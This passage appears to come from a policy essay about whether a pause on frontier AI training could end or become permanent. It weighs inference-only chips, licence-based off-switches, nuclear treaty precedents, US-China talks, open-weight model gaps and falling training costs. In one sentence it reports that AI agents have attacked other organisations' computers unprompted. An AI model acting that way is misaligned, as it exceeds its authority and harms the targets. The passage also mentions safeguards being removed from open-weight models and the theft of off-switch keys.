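Investors would have more to fear, because many are paying for models that developers have not yet trained. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some of that capacity could serve customers during a pause. But the company and its suppliers agreed to those sums expecting more capable models to bring in more revenue, and a ten-year halt could make some of the contracts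 unaffordable.

The three authors acknowledge that the plan would slow the advance of AI and write, "That, of course, is the point." They argue only that a pause is feasible and leave policymakers to decide whether to pause.

### How training could resume

In their newspaper article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain how to start and maintain the pause but not how to end it. Their colleague Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium", which sounds rather different from Holliday's temporary stop. Both can support the same paper because it offers a template that governments could adapt. Once a pause was in force, supporters who had agreed on the new chips might disagree about when to bring back the old kind.

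A sunset clause could end the legal ban on time, but developers would still have few chips to train with. The wait for more would depend partly on how the inference-only chips were designed. If engineers had made them by restricting a few operations on a general-purpose chip, they could restore those operations in a later version. Chips like the HC1 would be a poorer starting point. Taalas says it can put a new model into its design by changing only two metal layers, but this must be done before the chip leaves the factory, and the result is another chip with a fixed model.

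Manufacturers would be better off than American reactor builders were after their long gap, because they would have spent the pause making other advanced chips. They might still have lost the capacity to make certain parts. Most training chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data very quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production.

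The HC1 needs neither this memory nor this packaging. If governments and companies chose chips like it, the factories that make the two parts would lose most of their business, and many would probably close or switch to other products. New factories take several years to build. Most of this delay would disappear if the inference-only chips still used both parts. Governments that wanted to be able to restart could therefore favour chips that need both parts, though this would also preserve a supply that cheats could use.

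The first training runs would need far less than today's level of production. Factories working at 1% of the estimated American output for 2026 could make 100,000 chips in about a year and a half. The lack of hardware might add several years to the pause, but it could not make the pause permanent if governments and companies wanted to end it.

Getting all the governments involved to want to restart chip production may be harder. The United States and China would have to agree on a date or accept that one of them would start first. Countries that control essential supplies, such as the Netherlands, would have to allow exports again. Each government might worry that a rival would rebuild faster. But it would have more warning than under an ordinary pause, because the rival would have to build up its chip production before it could train a large model.

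Some companies would also have a financial reason to keep the pause. One analyst told Network World that a chip built around a model loses its value when the model becomes obsolete. The first new frontier model could therefore make investments in older chips worthless. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from abusing their market power. If no rival could legally release a better model, a monopolist would have a strong reason to argue that more safety research was needed before the pause ended.

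Other companies would push for training to restart. Nvidia would want to sell training chips again, and laboratories without an approved model would want to train one. Even the owners of approved models might prefer to sell something better if they thought they could stay ahead. But many of the firms with the most to gain from a restart would be small or would not exist yet, because the pause would have blocked their business.

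### Pauses that leave the chips in place

A government could stop training much faster by telling companies how to use the chips they already have. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers, as a stopgap until rules for resuming training are ready. Officials could lift the requirement in a day, and training could resume almost immediately.

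A company could also break such a rule almost immediately, since it would still have everything it needed. And if factories kept making training-capable chips, a compute overhang would build up during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) mathematically models a laboratory that catches up quickly after a pause because its computing power has kept growing. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a measure of accumulated risk during the pause and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. The added risk comes from the laboratory's existing model, which is slightly dangerous. The benefit shrinks if the pause starts later, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the total risk.

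An overhang therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of an early pause. But this result depends on the assumption that the danger from new AI models grows in proportion to the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, the rush after the pause could do more harm than this result suggests.

The hardwired pause would leave much less hardware available for that rush. New training chips would arrive gradually, and governments could stop again if the first new models alarmed them. Algorithms and manufacturing methods would still have improved during the pause, so some sudden progress would be possible. But governments would have a smaller jump to fear because the hardware would be rebuilt slowly, and this would weaken Barnett's overhang argument. Politicians could therefore be more willing to end the pause, even though the slow rebuilding also makes it hard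 to undo.

Chips with a built-in off-switch would be quicker to bring back into use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that need a steady supply of digital licences to keep working. The chip generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature using the matching public key built into its circuits. One calculation in the paper assumes two licences a day for each of about a thousand blocks on every chip. The authority could stop the chips by withholding licences and restart them by issuing new ones.

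But anyone who stole the secret key, or took control of the authority, could switch on a full set of training chips. Krueger argues for inference-only chips on the grounds that they could not advance frontier AI even if someone stole, seized or smuggled them. They offer that protection because they have no switch to enable training, so a later government that considered the danger over would have to replace them.

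## Whether rival states and open-weight models would end a freeze

The hardwired pause proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to stop. Many people doubt that a halt to AI could become permanent, because some government or company would eventually break it. A country that built advanced AI while the others waited might become enormously rich, and its rivals would have to restart or fall behind. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens. Governments have tried for years to stop one another from undercutting taxes on capital, but some countries still gain by doing so, and he thought the gains from AI would be far larger.

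### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva, but they did not agree on any inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union started testing again. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, so it must have been preparing during the talks.

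The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections, and that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. A secretive government can order its laboratories to stay ready, so the more open side may lose more during a halt.

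In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and that ban has lasted. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union would accept only three. Both countries tested more bombs after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

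Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing among those that became indefinite bans, but he doesn't mention that it collapsed. The treaty that followed about two years after the collapse was much narrower than the moratorium.

A later American halt is a better example of what he fears. In October 1992 a law stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt, and by the end of 2025 the United States had still not exploded another bomb, although the Senate refused in 1999 to ratify a treaty banning all tests. Rivalry did not end this halt, partly because Russia had also stopped. American laboratories also had a substitute for the tests, with generous funding to check ageing warheads using computer simulations and small experiments.

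### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except the five that already had them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, which the treaty's defenders consider a great success.

Critics point out that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. The five countries exempt from the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament but still have thousands of warheads.

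It is also unclear how much credit the treaty deserves. Many governments never wanted a bomb, or relied on American protection, and a government that has already decided against nuclear weapons loses little by signing. In a 2016 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their result depends on how well the data capture what governments intended before they joined.

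The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an original term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences had no end date, but it ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew. An agreement between rivals seems to last as long as the strongest parties want it to, whatever its original term.

Countries would be more tempted to cheat on an AI treaty than on a similar treaty for nuclear weapons. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, and advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. But nuclear weapons earn no money, and a country without them can rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. A country that secretly built a better AI model could use it in almost every industry, although it might have to explain its sudden gains.

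### The United States and China in late 2026

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks on AI, with a meeting due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two governments had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

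At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. President Trump said AI needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed and would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

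Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to train whatever models they like.

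Competition over chips makes a wider agreement harder. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls again, including on computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

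Amodei wants both chip controls and Chinese cooperation on slowing AI. When he published his first essay in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. American officials could answer that a pause would be easier to verify if China had fewer chips. But China would be agreeing to stop while behind, and might suspect that the United States wanted to preserve its lead.

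Neither government is close to accepting a freeze. That could change if both became frightened, since they would be looking at much the same evidence. For this reason, one commenter on Barnett's essay argued against treating countries' decisions as independent. Barnett expected less agreement among countries, and a single successful defector would be enough to break a freeze. In reply to a similar argument, he wrote that some dictators take great personal risks to gain power, as Vladimir Putin has in Ukraine, and that Sweden declined to impose the Covid lockdowns that other Western countries adopted.

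### How far behind the other models are

If the leading American companies stopped, Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would be the most likely to catch up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

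The lag is longer in hacking. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

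Other evidence suggests a bigger gap. The Decoder reports that the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind the leading American models at hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it acknowledges that private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can make the models look worse than they are.

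On most of these estimates, Chinese developers would catch up with a frozen American frontier within a year if they continued at their present pace. It is less clear whether they could go far beyond it. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. China called the accusation groundless and said many companies used the technique. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, it would slow once developers had no better American models to learn from.

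Chinese companies would also need enough chips. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in making its own, though he was defending American export controls at the time. The open-weight comparisons cannot rule out that a Chinese company or government laboratory has a better model it has not released.

Published weights would limit what a freeze could achieve even if every developer stopped. People who had downloaded a model could keep running it, remove its safeguards and adapt it to new tasks, and no government could be sure of finding every copy. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, so users would not need to remove them to get that help.

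Each copy of an open-weight model is only as capable as the original. To build a much better model, someone would still have to train it, though they could save work by starting from the published weights or using the old model to write code and training data. Open-weight models therefore don't prevent governments from holding AI near its present level of capability, though they make it nearly impossible to return to an earlier one.

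### How soon falling costs would undo a ban

A ban might also fail gradually, as training became cheap enough for more people to do it in secret. Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the cost of computing hardware by 1,000%, making it 11 times as expensive. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, about three and a half halvings, or 7 to 10 years, would cancel the increase.

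Better training methods would make this happen much sooner. Researchers associated with Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, the two trends together would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 4 a year and cancel out the 11-fold increase in less than two years.

That would only bring the cost back to where it was before the ban, when few companies could afford a frontier model. Suppose a training run cost $100 million before the ban and $1.1 billion just after it. The table shows how long the cost would take to fall back to $100 million, and then to $1 million, which many people and organisations could afford.

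| Assumed progress during the ban | Years until the run costs $100 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices halve every 2–3 years, no better methods | 7–10 | 20–30 |
| The same, and methods become 3 times as efficient each year | 1.7–1.8 | about 5 |
| Both trends at half that speed | 3.3–3.6 | 10–11 |
| Hardware prices halve every 6 years, methods become 1.2 times as efficient each year | 8 | 24 |

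The rows with slower progress are illustrations, not forecasts, but there are good reasons to expect some slowing. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that chip makers develop better hardware because it is so profitable. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, manufacturers would probably sell far fewer and have less money for research. Barnett's example assumes that prices would keep falling as before, even under a ban severe enough to transform the chip industry.

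A simple six-month pause on training would have much less effect. Astral Codex Ten sets out the argument that it would not slow hardware progress and would only slightly slow the development of better methods, because researchers would have fewer large models to test them on. Belrose observed that most pause proposals in 2023 left hardware research alone because chips have so many other uses. Such a pause would also not make chips 11 times as expensive.

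Barnett thought better methods came mainly from small experiments and shared ideas, which a ban on large training runs would barely affect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this. They estimated that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If that remains true, someone confined to small training runs would benefit much less from new methods than the table's second row suggests. However, a researcher might discover a method in a small experiment that helps someone who breaks the ban with a large cluster.

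Barnett also used the human brain to estimate how cheap training could eventually become. Carlsmith's median estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A person who has learned for 30 years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, has used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. A commenter objected that this assumes AI can learn as efficiently as people do. Barnett answered that he meant only that this would eventually become possible, and that the human genome is too small to contain much of what people know.

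MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at the same 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If Barnett is right, someone could one day build human-level AI without exceeding that limit. To prevent that, governments would have to lower the limit or stop the research that makes such efficient training possible. The draft takes the second approach.

### Whether enforcement would need a police state

As training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more people to enforce a ban. Barnett expected that one rich person would eventually be able to train an advanced model, and that anyone could then copy it. To stop progress in training methods, governments would also have to suppress research and discussion that most free countries allow. For these reasons, he feared a police state, though he called the conclusion uncertain.

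He illustrated it with the "freedom tag", an imaginary device from an earlier essay by Bostrom that everyone must wear around the neck and that records them constantly with cameras and microphones. Barnett also feared that such a regime would do harm long after the ban ended, and pointed out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

Belrose had a similar fear. She thought a global pause was unlikely, and that the institutions needed to enforce one would make the risk of permanent tyranny unacceptably high. She expected any pause that did happen to cover only some countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would work for laboratories elsewhere, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Countries outside the pause would try to get ahead, and countries inside it might be tempted to attack them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already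 written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

A halt that people can easily evade will not become a permanent freeze, but it will not give anyone much time to make AI safe either, because the dangerous work will continue elsewhere. If governments enforce a halt strictly everywhere, it can give safety researchers the time they need, but no foreign competitor will pressure governments to end it. Pause supporters therefore cannot rely on cheating to prevent a permanent freeze while also promising that nobody will cheat. Their opponents face a similar problem if they claim that a pause would both collapse and last forever. Belrose avoids this problem by presenting collapse and permanence as alternatives.

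The dilemma is less severe if enforcement weakens over time, because a ban could then last long enough for researchers to make enough progress on safety without becoming permanent. In the last row of the table, training remains more expensive than before the ban for 8 years but becomes widely affordable after 24. A ban with costs like these could work for a decade and then become very hard to maintain. That would still be too short for people who think alignment will take 50 years, and nobody can choose how fast costs fall.

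Several commenters doubted that a long halt would need anything like Bostrom's necklace. One wrote that if AI had hardly changed between 2030 and 2230, their first guess would be that strong social norms and controls on specialised hardware had held it back. The same commenter admitted that they would be very surprised if such controls could work without watching everyone. Barnett doubted that a lasting taboo against AI would take hold, because few people were disgusted by GPT-4, and video games used the same kind of chips. Greg Colbourn, who wanted an immediate global pause, replied that eugenics had once been respectable too, and that governments would at first need to ban only large concentrations of chips.

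The commenters have the better case, at least for the first years. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors would have to watch companies and data centres but not every home. But whoever controlled the world's supply of computing hardware would have great power over everyone else. An international body could abuse that power by letting its most influential members keep training models while enforcing the ban on other countries.

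Barnett accepted that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought there was too little evidence that one was, and cited GPT-4's apparent grasp of human morality as a reason for optimism. Since then, AI agents have attacked other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. These attacks make stricter measures easier to defend, but they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent or that a police state would prevent it.

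### Where the freeze applies

If only the leading country froze AI, the freeze would quickly come under pressure. If the United States stopped alone, China could catch up within months, and American politicians would face demands to restart even if China could not get much further. Sanders' data-centre bill is meant to slow this by banning exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. A country that does not lead could keep its freeze much longer by using foreign models, as Europe uses imported GM crops. Such a freeze might never end, but it would do little to stop AI elsewhere.

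A freeze on open civilian work could last longer if military projects continued. The armed forces would have little reason to oppose it, as with American reactors, and governments would not have to fall behind their rivals. The 1963 test ban, for example, stopped the tests that spread fallout over the public but let weapons programmes continue testing underground.

Governments might also agree to stop military work and then cheat. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme until the early 1990s. In AI, a public ban with secret military development could be the worst combination, because people would lose the medical and economic benefits of new models, outside researchers could not examine the most dangerous ones, and rival states would still be racing. The agreement on human involvement that Bessent described would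 not prevent this, because it concerns decisions to use force.

A global freeze that covered both civilian and military work would remove the usual pressure from competitors, as Bostrom warned. It would also be the hardest kind to start, since at least the United States and China would have to accept inspections of their most valuable technology. Either could still leave if it stopped trusting the other or came to want advanced AI more than it feared it. For the freeze to be permanent, successive governments would have to keep choosing to stay in it while training became cheaper. The partial test ban has lasted 63 years, but it let its members keep developing nuclear weapons.
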